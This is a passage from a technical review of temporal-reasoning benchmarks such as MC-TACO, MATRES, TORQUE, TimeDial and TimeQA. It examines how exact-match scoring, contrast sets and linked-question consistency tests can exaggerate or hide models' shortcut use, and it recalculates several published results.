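Agreement among four workers should keep such errors rare, but the workers can share a questionable reading. The article about the chairman quotes only a short remark, and someone who thinks the question is about that remark could reasonably answer "twenty seconds". Under exact match, that one disagreement would make the whole question count as wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite disagreement with the labels as a reason their expert scored below 100%.

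In *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) list other flaws. Some questions contain the same candidate more than once, and in some all the candidates have the same label. They warn that models that haven't been trained on similar data may handle this noise badly.

Another objection to all-or-nothing scoring is that it distorts trends. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates many of the cases in which an ability seems absent in small models and appears suddenly in larger ones. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, the chances of getting each digit right multiply, as they do for MC-TACO's candidates. When they scored the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by the number of wrong tokens instead, the scores rose smoothly with model size. They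 also created a jump where none had existed by giving image classifiers credit only for getting every image in a group right.

On a test with seven candidates per question, steady progress on single candidates would look like this:

| Candidates right | Exact match, if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

Exact match rises four times as much over the last ten points of accuracy as over the first ten. A sharp rise in exact match would therefore be weak evidence that a model had stopped using a shortcut and started to reason.

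Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors aren't independent, and they don't claim that sudden abilities are impossible. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that graded measures smooth out some jumps but that others persist. The objection is to reading too much into the shape of a curve, and exact match is still a sensible measure for someone who needs every verdict on a question to be right. Researchers who report exact match should also report the share of candidates labelled correctly, which would make most of the estimates above unnecessary.

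### Scores since 2020

Fine-tuned models improved quickly. In *Adversarial Training for Commonsense Inference*, Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with a method they call ALICE. It slightly alters the numbers that represent each word during training, to make the model's answers less sensitive to small changes in the input. The table shows this result with others from 2020 to 2025.

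| Model | How it did the task | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | Fine-tuned | 76.9 | 51.1 |
| RoBERTa with ALICE | Fine-tuned | 79.5 | 56.5 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | Fine-tuned, with normalised numbers | 79.5 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted without examples | 35.9 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted with examples | 65.3 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Prompted with examples, chain of thought | 67.7 | 51.7 |
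| GPT-4o mini | Prompted with examples, counterfactual questions | 78.6 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted with examples, chain of thought | 73.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted with examples, counterfactual questions | 80.2 | 66.2 |

The GPT-4 scores come from Qiu and colleagues, who conclude that large language models lacked a consistent understanding of time in stories, since even GPT-4 scored far below humans on exact match and below a fine-tuned RoBERTa on F1. But adding a few examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's exact match by 22 points. Those examples probably gave it little information about how long events take, so part of its low score without examples may come from uncertainty about how many candidates to accept or how strictly to judge them.

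The examples also raised the F1 of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to 65.0, almost the same as GPT-4's 65.3. But its exact match was only 33.6, nearly 17 points below GPT-4's, a gap that F1 alone would not have shown.

Qiu and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama models, which did much worse. Without examples, the first-generation models scored between 14% and 18% on exact match, about the same as rejecting every candidate. The comparison with GPT-4 isn't entirely fair, because the GPT models saw all the candidates for a question at once and the Llama models saw them one at a time. Kim and Hwang's results suggest that this matters, since GPT-4o with chain of thought scored 50.3% when it judged candidates separately and 65.6% when it saw them together. Seeing the other candidates makes it easier to keep the judgments consistent, but it may also let a model infer the intended range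 from the options.

Qiu and colleagues found that questions about duration and typical time were the hardest and those about stationarity were relatively easy. This ranking may partly reflect the number of candidates per question, since each one is another chance for a model to make a mistake. Duration questions have, on average, three times as many candidates as stationarity questions. If a model got 88.6% of candidates right in both categories, with independent errors, its exact match would be about 69% on a stationarity question with the average number of candidates for its category and 32% on the equivalent duration question.

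Kim and Hwang report the highest scores in the table. In their method, a model changes the time in a candidate, for example from "1 year" to "centuries", judges the altered version, and then reconsiders the original. This raised GPT-4o mini's score by seven points and GPT-4o's by less than one point, a gain that means little on a sample of 1,000 question-answer pairs, or about 140 questions. GPT-4o's 66.2% is still ten points below the expert's score, though with samples this small, even that gap could be due to chance.

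There seem to be no published MC-TACO exact-match scores for models released in 2026. New scores would be hard to interpret because models may have trained on the questions. The benchmark is freely available in CogComp's *MC-TACO* repository, and *SUPERNOVA* (2026), which uses Natural Instructions tasks for reinforcement learning, lists two tasks based on MC-TACO.

Recent studies that do use the benchmark often score it differently. *TComQA* (2025) has a model write its own answers and measures how similar they are in meaning to the reference answers. *MDM-Prime-v2* (2026) reports accuracy on single candidates. Its 1.1-billion-parameter model, which generates text by filling in hidden tokens, scored 66.1%, compared with 35.1% and 40.9% for two models trained on the same data. The researchers describe this as an advantage in temporal reasoning. However, the 2019 score for always answering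 "likely" implies that roughly six in ten candidates are unlikely, so a model would get about 60% accuracy by rejecting every candidate and about 40% by accepting every one. Most of the improvement could therefore come from rejecting more candidates rather than from better temporal reasoning. Exact match would help to distinguish the two, since rejecting every candidate scores only 17.4% on that measure.

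## Contrast sets for MC-TACO and MATRES

A contrast set can catch a model that ignores the sentence an MC-TACO question is about. Such a model might accept "every other night" and reject "every other year" whenever a question asks how often somebody drinks. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, two of which, MC-TACO and MATRES, are mainly about time. In MATRES, a model has to work out which of two events in a news article happened first.

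### Filling in the area around a test item

Gardner and colleagues trace shortcuts to gaps in the data. If every drinker in a dataset drinks a lot, the rule above never fails in training or testing. They describe real examples in DROP, a reading test about numbers and events in Wikipedia paragraphs. The most common answer to its "How many" questions is 2, and its questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph.

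Nobody can write enough new items to fill every gap, so the method fills in only the area around individual test items. The right labels divide the space of all possible items into regions. For a test item *x*, the researchers define the local decision boundary as the set

{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε}

Here *x*′ is a nearby item, *y*′ is its correct label, *d* measures how different the two items are, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually one in which *y*′ differs from the label of *x*. Under the published consistency scores, a model gets credit only if it answers the original item and every edited one correctly.

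There is no agreed formula for the distance between two sentences, so the researchers leave both the distance and the choice of edits to expert judgement. They want the edits to be made by the dataset's own makers, who know best what it should test. The makers list the phenomena that matter, such as tense, then draw items from the test set and edit them. Each edit should change the right answer but be small enough to keep any artefacts in the original. Three of MC-TACO's four creators were on the team, and one of them, Qiang Ning, had also created MATRES with two colleagues.

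The editors should not look at a model's answers while they work. Otherwise, they would tend to write items that model gets wrong, much as WinoGrande's filter kept sentences that were hard for RoBERTa. The researchers accept testing a model on a few early edits, and they concede that people who edit an existing dataset may already have current models' weaknesses in mind.

To make an adversarial example, researchers look for a change, such as a synonym or a typo, that alters the model's answer but not the right answer. Adversarial examples therefore reveal models that react to irrelevant changes, whereas contrast sets reveal models that miss relevant ones. No adversarial example could change the answer of a model that always answered "likely", but that model would fail every contrast set in which a label changes.

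### From an alcoholic to a man of healthy habits

In one MC-TACO sentence, a woman in Ranchipur meets her former lover Tom Ransome, "now a dissolute alcoholic". The question is how frequently Tom drinks, and "Every other night" is a likely answer. The editors kept the question but replaced the description of Tom with "who keeps very healthy habits", which makes "Every other night" unlikely.

A model that labels the answer using only the question will give the same label both times, so one label must be wrong. The mirrored items in Balanced COPA work the same way. But the sentence itself still contains clues after the edit, so a model that only associates "alcoholic" with frequent drinking and "healthy" with rare drinking would pass. An edit such as "who gave up drinking after years as an alcoholic" would be harder to pass by association, because it keeps the word "alcoholic" but still changes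 the answer.

Both labels are also debatable. A dissolute alcoholic probably drinks every night, and many people with healthy habits have a glass of wine every other night. Four crowd workers agreed on the original label. Two annotators wrote and checked all the edited items in about 12 hours, or roughly a minute per question-answer pair.

The editors tried to keep each question dependent on the same temporal knowledge. They also changed the candidate answers where necessary, so that every edited question had both plausible and implausible answers. These changes make the edited questions differ from the originals in a way unrelated to the sentence.

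### Event order, tense and conjunctions in MATRES

MATRES labels the temporal order of pairs of events in about 300 news articles. Two annotators wrote 401 edited versions of 239 items from its test section in about 25 hours. In one original sentence, "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", the picking came first. In another, at the end of a police-style report, a chief says that more than 200 people "were watching" a volleyball game, so the watching came before the saying.

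The editors made three main kinds of change. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because some edits combine several kinds. The accuracies are for CogCompTime 2.0, a system built to put events in order.

| Edit | Example | Which event comes first | Share of edits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of mention | "Once Colonel Collins was picked ..., she followed ..." | Still the picking | 49% | 66.5% |
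| Tense | "were watching" becomes "would be watching" | Now the saying | 31% | 61.8% |
| Conjunction | "once she was picked" becomes "before she was picked" | Now the following | 24% | 60.0% |
| Other | | | 10% | 61.8% |

The first kind of edit reverses the order in which the text mentions the events but not the order in which they happened. It can still expose the shortcut of assuming that the first event mentioned happened first. A model that relies on this shortcut gets the original sentence about Collins wrong and the reordered one right, so it is not consistent on the set.

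The evidence is weak for Gardner and colleagues' conclusion that the system handles the order of mention better than conjunctions. The shares imply about 196 edits to the order of mention and 96 to conjunctions, and with samples that small, chance alone would produce a gap of 6.5 points or more over a quarter of the time.

### What the consistency scores show

The table gives the results for both datasets and for a third, on sentence parsing, which is included because its consistency score looks very different. The fifth column shows the consistency expected if success on an edited item were independent of success on the original.

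| Dataset | Model | Original items | Edited items | Consistency, if unrelated | Consistency, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (exact match) | RoBERTa-base | 38.0% | 14.0% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| MATRES (accuracy) | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2% | 63.3% | About 34% | 40.6% |
| Parsing (accuracy) | Parser with ELMo | 64.7% | 46.0% | 29.8% | 17.3% |

The expected figure for MC-TACO is 0.38 × 0.14 = 5.3%. For MATRES, which has about 1.7 edits per original, it is 0.732 × 0.633^1.7, or about 34%.

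MC-TACO's consistency could have been anywhere from zero to 14.0%, because a pair counts as correct only if the model also gets the edited question right, and RoBERTa did that 14.0% of the time. A shortcut that works on the original question because it ignores what the editors changed would push consistency towards zero. The actual figure, 8.0%, is slightly higher than it would be if results on the original and edited questions were unrelated. RoBERTa got the edited version right for 21% of the questions it had answered correctly in the original (8 out of 38), and for 10% of the rest (6 out of 62).

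The parser shows the opposite pattern. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", for example, the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". The editors changed "local US commanders" to "great urgency", so that the phrase belongs to "demanded". The parser got exactly one sentence right in 64.7 + 46.0 − 2 × 17.3 = 76% of pairs. If it chooses only between the two candidate words, it attached the phrase to the same word both times in those pairs. Gardner and colleagues infer that it relies on the words before the phrase and makes little use of the phrase's content. This is good evidence of a shortcut, and there is no comparable evidence for MC-TACO or MATRES.

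RoBERTa may still have used a shortcut. As with the Winograd pairs, some questions are harder than others, which raises consistency and could hide it. The drop is better evidence against RoBERTa, because it lost 30 of every 38 questions it had answered correctly.

### How many questions the editors changed

How much the gap between 8.0% and 5.3% matters depends on the number of questions, which is hard to establish. Gardner and colleagues report "646 perturbed question-answer pairs that form 646 contrast sets". If each pair were a separate test item, RoBERTa would have labelled only 14.0% of single candidates correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

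The score must therefore count whole questions, each with several candidates. There can't have been 646 questions either, unless the researchers rounded to whole percentages. Getting 245 out of 646 right is 37.9%, and 246 is 38.1%, so no result gives 38.0%, and none gives 14.0% either. About 100 questions would fit all three scores, and would mean 6.5 candidates per question, close to the average of seven in MC-TACO as a whole. The published MATRES percentages, by contrast, exactly match counts of 175 of 239 originals, 254 of 401 edits and 97 of 239 sets.

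If there were 100 questions, RoBERTa got eight pairs right, when about five would be expected if its results within each pair were unrelated. Chance could easily explain that difference but not the 24-point drop, although the drop's margin of error would be about 11 points either way.

### Other explanations for the drop

To check whether the edited questions were simply harder, Gardner and colleagues took some of the tests themselves, with nobody answering items they had edited. They did this for four datasets: IMDb (film reviews), PERSPECTRUM (arguments for and against a claim), Quoref (working out whom or what a passage refers to) and ROPES (applying a background text to a new situation).

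| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Model, original | Model, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 84.2 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 70.5 | 55.4 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 47.7 | 32.5 |

People's scores fell much less than the models' on three of the four datasets. The exception was Quoref, where people's scores fell by 6.8 points, nearly half of the model's 15.1-point drop. Some Quoref edits made questions harder for anyone by adding a step, such as asking for a person's nationality instead of their name.

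Nobody reported a human score on the edited MC-TACO or MATRES items. Wenzel and Jatowt write that humans succeed on contrast sets while models often don't, and give MC-TACO as their example, so a reader could easily conclude that people were tested on it too. People may well do fine on it, but results from the four other datasets can't establish that, particularly when the labels are as debatable as the one in the example about Tom's drinking.

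The change in the candidate answers is a more specific worry. The constant-answer scores reported by Zhou and colleagues imply that all the candidates have the same label in 29.5% of the original questions, so a model can do well on those by strongly favoring one label. The editors aimed to give every edited question a mixture of labels, and that strategy never works on mixed questions.

The table shows how much this could matter if 29.5% of the original questions in the contrast sets also had uniform labels and RoBERTa scored 38% overall on the originals.

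| Score on uniform questions | Implied score on mixed questions | Drop left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 38% | 24 points |
| 60% | 29% | 15 points |
| 80% | 20% | 6 points |
| 95% | 14% | None |

The last row seems unlikely, but something close to the second is quite possible, and it would remove more than a third of the drop. The editors may also have chosen fewer uniform questions than the assumption implies. RoBERTa scored 38.0% on their originals, lower than the 43.6% that Zhou and colleagues report for it on the full test set, though with about 100 questions the difference could be chance. Anyone with the model's answers could settle this by scoring only the originals with mixed labels.

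MATRES has no candidate lists, so this objection doesn't apply to it. Its drop of 9.9 points is smaller but easier to interpret.

### Why passing proves little

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, since a model that passes may still fail on edits that nobody wrote. Suppose a model fails on 10% of the reasonable edits to a sentence. A contrast set with one edit will miss the problem 90% of the time, and one with four unrelated edits will miss it 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Consistency is therefore an upper bound on how well the model handles reasonable edits to an item.

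We can't tell from a wrong answer alone why a model failed, either. A model may get the edited question about Tom wrong because it ignored the sentence, or because it used the sentence but had a poor estimate of how often healthy people drink. Gardner and colleagues conclude that models have "overfit" to artefacts in the datasets. That seems right for the parser, but it is one of several explanations for the MC-TACO results.

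*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) repeated the tests with Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model whose training included MC-TACO's training data. Its consistency on MC-TACO was much higher than RoBERTa's, but still low. Chain-of-thought prompting alone didn't raise consistency on any dataset. Sampling several chains and taking the most common answer helped only on MC-TACO and MATRES.

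Gupta and colleagues emphasise that Flan-T5 scored far higher on the original items than on consistency, although random errors alone would cause some gap. Flan-T5 dates from 2022, so its results are a poor guide to current models.

### Contrast sets written by software

Expert editing is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Gardner and colleagues doubted that automation would work for difficult edits, because software that can reliably edit an example so that its correct answer changes usually has to be able to do the task already.

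*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) partly automates the creation of contrast sets. It uses a version of T5 that rewrites chosen parts of a sentence. A user specifies the role of each part, such as who acted or when, and the change to make, such as a new tense or position. The human editors made much the same changes to MATRES. Two of the researchers checked the system's first suggestion for each of 100 MATRES items. In 71 cases, the suggestion changed the right answer and was fluent or needed only minor repairs.

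People still have to label the edited examples. If every edit were simply assumed to reverse the right answer, even a perfect model might score only about 71%, and the missing 29 points would look like evidence of a shortcut. Ross and colleagues also warn that a low model score is weak evidence of a contrast set's quality, because its makers can deliberately lower scores by aiming every edit at a known weakness.

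Edits meant to preserve the right answer can also be faulty. Gupta and colleagues examined five programs that make adversarial examples for NLI. With three of them, about 40% of the edits changed the right answer, according to labels from GPT-4, whose error rate they estimated at 10–20%. One program seemed to make GPT-2 XL answer wrongly 94.9% of the time. The figure fell to 6% once they excluded edits that changed the right answer and edits that a detector flagged as attacks. They had trained the detector on that program's output, which probably accounts for part of the fall.

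Templates avoid most labelling errors when the order of events is already known. *Burn After Reading* (2025) introduces TempVS, which tests whether models can identify the order of events in a series of pictures. Software takes two events from the captions and writes a true statement that the later event came after the earlier one, then swaps the events to make a false statement. Both statements contain the same words, so no single word can reveal the label. A model might still use common sense to choose the right label without the pictures, for example because people eat a cake after baking it, so a partial-input test without the pictures would be useful. TempVS also separately tests whether the model can match events to pictures, which helps distinguish a failure to recognise events from a failure to put them in order.

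Other automatic tests link questions that should have the same answer. *Temporal Referential Consistency* (2025) takes questions about what came before or after an event and replaces the event with its date. For example, "Which club did the footballer join after leaving his first one?" might become "Which club did the footballer join after 2015?" A model that changes its answer is wrong on at least one version. But a model that ignores the time reference and always names the footballer's most famous club would be perfectly consistent. A contrast set would catch this by changing "after" to "before".

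That change also lets researchers find some errors without labels. Kim and Hwang point out that models often confuse "before" and "after", although the two exclude each other. If a model predicts that one event happened both before and after another, at least one answer must be wrong, though the method can't show which.

Language models can now write the items, which makes label errors harder to rule out. *TComQA* reports a precision of just over 80% for temporal commonsense questions that language models extracted from text. These questions aren't contrast sets, but if each item in a contrast pair had an independent 20% chance of a wrong label, both labels would be right in only 64% of pairs, and a perfect model's consistency would be 64%.

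*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also uses models as checkers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote pairs of options, one immediate and one long-term. Claude and Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored each pair from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including whether the options matched in length, grammar and tone, and whether pairs meant to leave time implicit contained any time words. The researchers revised or discarded pairs that averaged below 3.5 and randomised the order of the options.

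These checks cover many of the artefacts found in older datasets. However, one of the two judges also wrote the items, and may miss patterns in its own writing. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" thousands of times when asked for contradictions. A judge that sees one pair at a time can't detect that kind of repetition, but a simple classifier trained on the finished options could.

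## TORQUE, TimeDial and TimeQA, written to defeat word matching

TORQUE, TimeDial and TimeQA were designed to defeat shortcuts from the start, whereas Gardner and colleagues edited MC-TACO and MATRES after those benchmarks were finished. TORQUE asks which events in a passage came before, during or after another event, then repeats the question with a different time relation. TimeDial includes wrong answers copied from the dialogue. One set of TimeQA questions avoids repeating the dates in the text.

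### TORQUE and the breakfast question

For *TORQUE*, Ning, Wu and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers mark the events in short news passages and write questions about the order of those events. Each event is a single verb or noun, and a two-sentence passage contains about eight. The model must label every word in the passage as an answer or not, and a question can have several answers or none.

One of their examples is the sentence "He ate his breakfast and went out." If the question is what happened after he ate his breakfast, the answer is "went". But the question already mentions the eating, so "went" is the only event left, and a model can pick it without knowing what "after" means. To prevent this, they add two contrast questions: what happened before he ate his breakfast, and what happened while he was eating it. Neither has an answer in the sentence, so a model that always picks the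 remaining event gets only one of the three questions right.

Existing models made this kind of mistake. A version of BERT trained on a general reading-comprehension dataset answered "a landslide" whether it was asked what happened before a woman was trapped, while she was trapped, or afterward.

The contrast questions don't catch every shortcut. A model gets all three breakfast questions right if it assumes that events happened in the order they are mentioned, a shortcut that some of the MATRES edits exposed. Catching it requires a passage that describes events out of order, such as "He went out after eating his breakfast."

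The table shows results for RoBERTa-large, the best model tested, and for one of the researchers, who answered a sample of questions.

| | F1 | Exact match | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 75.2 | 51.1 | 34.5 |
| Human | 95.3 | 84.5 | 82.5 |
| Gap | 20.1 | 33.4 | 48.0 |

Wenzel and Jatowt point to the widening gap here too but, as with MC-TACO, random errors alone would widen it.

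It is also unclear how strict the consistency score is. Ning and colleagues write in the text that a group of linked questions counts only if the model's answers match exactly on every question, but in the caption to their results they require only an F1 of at least 80% on each. Under the caption's rule, a model that picks both right events and one wrong one passes, because its F1 is exactly 80%, the same as BERT's on the MC-TACO question about the chairman.

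The human scores fit the caption better. The published percentages correspond to 82 exact answers out of 97 and 33 passed groups out of 40. If every answer in a group had to be exact, the 15 inexact answers would all have to fall in the seven failed groups, which would contain only about 17 questions in total. That is possible, but the 80% rule is a more likely explanation. With 40 groups, the human score has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, which is far too small to explain the gap.

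If the caption is right, exact match and consistency use different thresholds, so we can't calculate from exact match what consistency would be if errors were random. Ning and colleagues could fix this by reporting how many individual questions reach an F1 of 80%.

The contrast questions may have introduced a new cue. The workers' original questions have 2.4 answers on average and the modified ones 1.7. The difference is larger among the three fixed questions that come with every passage, where the one about what has already happened averages 4.0 answers and those about what is happening now and what is still to come average 1.4. A model could therefore learn from a question's wording roughly how many events to pick. When RoBERTa trained on only a tenth of the data, it labelled every word "not an answer", which is correct for any question with no answers.

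Some of RoBERTa's errors may come from its training data. A second round of workers checked the answers in the development and test sets, but not in the training set. The researchers had added random events as fake answers to keep these workers alert, and about 12% of these events turned out to be correct, so the original workers had evidently missed some answers. Such gaps remain in the training set, and a model that learned to leave out the same kinds of answers would lose marks for it on the test.

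### TimeDial and its copied distractors

Qin, Gupta and colleagues (2021) built the 1,104 test items in *TIMEDIAL* from everyday English dialogues, hiding one time expression in each. In one, a customer wants to rent a house for six weeks, but the owner will only rent it for two months. The customer replies that the holiday lasts only ___, but that a brother's family would probably take the house for the other two weeks. The right options are "six weeks" and "45 days". The wrong ones are "two months" and "six decades".

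The annotators wrote two wrong options for each gap. They first looked for another time phrase in the dialogue that fit the gap but was wrong, such as "two months". If they found none, they reused a number from the dialogue, as in "six decades". They could write whatever they liked only if that also failed. A model that chooses options because they repeat words or numbers from the dialogue should therefore often be wrong.

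The score is 2-best accuracy. A model ranks the four options and gets credit only if the two right ones come first and second. One of the six possible pairs is right, so guessing scores 16.7%. As Qin and colleagues note, this is stricter than judging each option separately. But it is more lenient than MC-TACO's exact match, because the model doesn't have to determine how many options are right. It could rate all four as likely and still get full credit if the two right ones rank highest.

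The table shows the larger models' results after training on other dialogues from the same source. Their input was either the turn with the gap alone, that turn and its neighbours, or the whole dialogue.

| Model | Turn with the gap | With neighbouring turns | Whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, judging each option | 50.5% | 58.0% | 53.2% |
| BERT, filling the gap | 60.3% | 68.4% | 69.9% |
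| T5 | 66.7% | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| Human | | | 97.8% |

The whole dialogue added only 2.7 points to the BERT classifier's score, and it did better when it saw just the neighbouring turns. T5, the best model, used the rest of the dialogue more, but 86% of its advantage over guessing came from the single turn with the gap. Relying on that turn isn't necessarily a shortcut, because a person can sometimes do the same. In another dialogue, a waiter apologises for checking that a customer is over ___, with the options "18 years old", "21 years old", "30 years old" and "4 years old". A person could answer that without reading that the customer ordered wine.

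Qin and colleagues' most direct evidence of word matching is that the BERT classifier picked 52% of the wrong options that annotators had copied whole from the dialogue. A model that guessed would also pick about half of them, since every model picks two of the four options, so the comparison with the classifier's other errors is more convincing. The classifier got 46.8% of the dialogues wrong. Even if it picked both wrong options in each of those dialogues, it picked at most 46.8% of all the wrong options. It was therefore worse at rejecting copied phrases than at rejecting the other wrong options.

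Copied phrases may simply be harder to reject because they had to fit the gap, whereas "six decades" is an absurd length for a holiday. A fairer comparison would replace "two months" with an equally plausible wrong answer that isn't in the dialogue, such as "ten weeks".

The classifier may also have learned in training to prefer phrases copied from the dialogue. The training dialogues had no human-written wrong options, so other time expressions were used as wrong answers. The TimeDial paper describes these in one place as coming from the same dialogue and in another as coming from a pool of 2,153 expressions. The pool seems likelier, because each training gap has three wrong answers and many of the training dialogues contain fewer than three time expressions. Most of the wrong answers in training would then have been absent from the dialogue, whereas a right answer like "six weeks" sometimes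 occurs in it twice. Preferring phrases from the dialogue would therefore have helped in training, but it leads to wrong answers on TimeDial.

### TimeQA's easy and hard questions

Chen, Wang and Wang (2021) introduced TimeQA in *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions*. They collected facts that change over time, such as which team a player belonged to, and matched them to Wikipedia articles. A model reads the article and gives a short answer, with no options to choose from. Exact match here means that the answer's words match a reference answer.

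The article on LeBron James, for example, contains "Cleveland Cavaliers (2003–2010)". An easy question asks which team he played for between 2003 and 2010, and a model can answer it by looking for those dates. A hard question asks about 2007, which isn't in the phrase, so the model has to work out that 2007 falls between 2003 and 2010.

The table shows exact-match scores. FiD and BigBird, both models for long documents, had already been trained on a large set of general questions.

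| | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, also trained on TimeQA | 60.5% | 46.8% | 13.7 |
| BigBird, also trained on TimeQA | 51.2% | 42.4% | 8.8 |
| FiD, not trained on TimeQA | 23.3% | 16.0% | 7.3 |
| BigBird, not trained on TimeQA | 28.6% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| Human | 89.0% | 87.0% | 2.0 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop from easy to hard questions to a failure of temporal reasoning, while Wenzel and Jatowt attribute it to shallow pattern matching. But Chen and colleagues trained separate models for the two sets. The FiD model that scored 46.8% had trained on hard questions, where matching dates was much less useful. Its score shows that the hard set is harder to learn, but it doesn't show that a model that had learned to match dates failed when the dates were removed. Testing for that failure would require training a model on the easy questions and testing it on the hard ones.

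The models that never trained on TimeQA answered both sets and also did worse on the hard one, but their scores are too low to interpret easily. About 15% of the hard questions have no answer in the article, so a program that always replied "unanswerable" would score 15.1%, just below FiD's 16.0%.

Chen and colleagues' error analysis gives better evidence. About a third of the easy questions use dates that the article doesn't state. On development questions, FiD got about 64% right when the dates were in the article and 49% when they weren't. It scored 45.3% on the hard development questions, so most of the difference between easy and hard seems to come from whether the dates appear in the text. Part of that difference could still arise because articles that state their dates are clearer in general.

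The 13.7-point drop may also be too large. *Fusing Temporal Graphs into Transformers for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2023) reports that even extensive tuning did not reproduce FiD's score on the easy questions. *AdapTime* (2026) lists a fine-tuned T5 model that scores 60.0% on easy questions and 55.6% on hard ones, a drop of only 4.4 points.

Chen and colleagues also took questions that their best model had answered correctly and changed the dates at random three times, always within the period in which the answer was true. The model kept its correct answer only 66% of the time. A model that ignored dates would have kept all its answers, so this one does react to dates, but often wrongly.

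### Distractors that create the opposite cue

A benchmark designed to defeat word matching can create the opposite shortcut. If wrong options tend to repeat phrases from the dialogue, a model could score well by rejecting options that contain those phrases, again without reasoning about time.

TimeDial's published figures allow a rough estimate of how well this could work. The annotators wrote about 45% of the wrong options freely and took a phrase or number from the dialogue for the other 55%. Suppose that right options never repeat anything from the dialogue, and that a model rejects every option that does and guesses among the rest. With both wrong options rejected, it is always right. With one rejected, it has to choose two options out of three and is right a third of the time, and with neither rejected it is right a sixth of the time. If the two wrong options are independent of each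 other, the expected score is:

0.55² × 1 + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 1/3 + 0.45² × 1/6 ≈ 50%

That is three times chance and close to the BERT classifier's 53.2%. The real figure must be lower, since "six weeks" is a correct answer that appears in the dialogue. Anyone with the dataset could calculate it, but there seems to be no published result.

The danger was probably small for the models in the table, because TimeDial has no training set of its own from which a model could learn that copied phrases are wrong. The classifier could have learned this rule if its training distractors came from the same dialogue, but its 52% error rate on copied phrases suggests that it didn't. The risk is greater for anyone who trains a model on distractors made using TimeDial's rules.

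Studies of other tasks show that fixing one cue can leave or create another. *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond* (2023) examines multiple-choice questions about images, where the wrong answers are right answers to other questions. Software chooses wrong answers that are relevant to the question but not so similar to the right answer that they might also be correct. The wrong answers all come from the same narrow range of similarity, so they tend to share traits that a model could learn.

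NLI models often treat high word overlap between premise and hypothesis as a sign of entailment. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) found that they also treat low overlap as a sign of non-entailment, and that existing methods for removing overlap bias don't remove this tendency. Both tendencies follow the same rule, so this isn't quite the right test for TimeDial, which would need to check whether models learn the opposite rule and count high overlap against an answer.

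*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models which of two tasks takes longer. Random pairs were too easy, so it used 11 pairs in which the more complex task takes less time. GPT-5 got only two right. The paper concludes that GPT-5 relies on complexity, which is plausible, but if all three models in the comparison had guessed at random, there would still be about a 10% chance of at least one scoring this low. A high score wouldn't show that a model can judge durations either, because always choosing the simpler task would get all 11 right.

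Adding 11 pairs in which the more complex task does take longer would fix this by balancing the test. Both rules would then score 50%, as they do on mirrored items like those in Balanced COPA. In training data, the right share of counterexamples seems to depend on the shortcut. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, measured the share a training set needs before a model does equally well with and without a shortcut's help. They found that shortcuts that were easier to learn required a smaller share of counterexamples.

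### Linked questions in 2025 and 2026

Several newer tests use logically related questions. Kim and Hwang used pairs of "before" and "after" questions from TempEvalQA-Bi, where the two answers in a pair can't both be yes. They published the share of single questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and the share of pairs in which it made at least one error. The other columns in the table are calculated from these two figures.

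| Method | Questions right | Both right | Contradictory answers | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.4% | 42.4% | 46.0% | 11.6% |
| Chain of thought | 69.6% | 50.0% | 39.2% | 10.8% |
| Reviewing its own answer | 63.6% | 55.4% | 16.4% | 28.2% |
| Counterfactual questions | 75.9% | 67.3% | 17.2% | 15.5% |

When Llama reviewed its own answers, its contradictions fell by almost two thirds, but it got slightly fewer individual questions right. It became more consistent partly because it answered both questions wrong in many more pairs. Kim and Hwang's own method, which uses counterfactual questions, cut contradictions about as much and also raised accuracy.

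*Temporal Referential Consistency* handles this problem by also reporting a combined score, which requires a model's two answers to be both identical and correct.

The most thorough recent test is *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, October 2026). They wrote 360 short narratives and asked five models how each pair of events in a narrative is related in time. There are 13 possible relations, such as "before", "overlaps" and "during". The models answered for each pair in both directions, so if one answer is that A comes before B, the other should be that B comes after A. The table leaves out the weakest model, which gave almost no usable answers. The last two columns cover only the pairs each model answered, which differ between models.

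| Model | Contradictory pairs | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "before" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.3% | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.4% | 72.8% | 62.0% |
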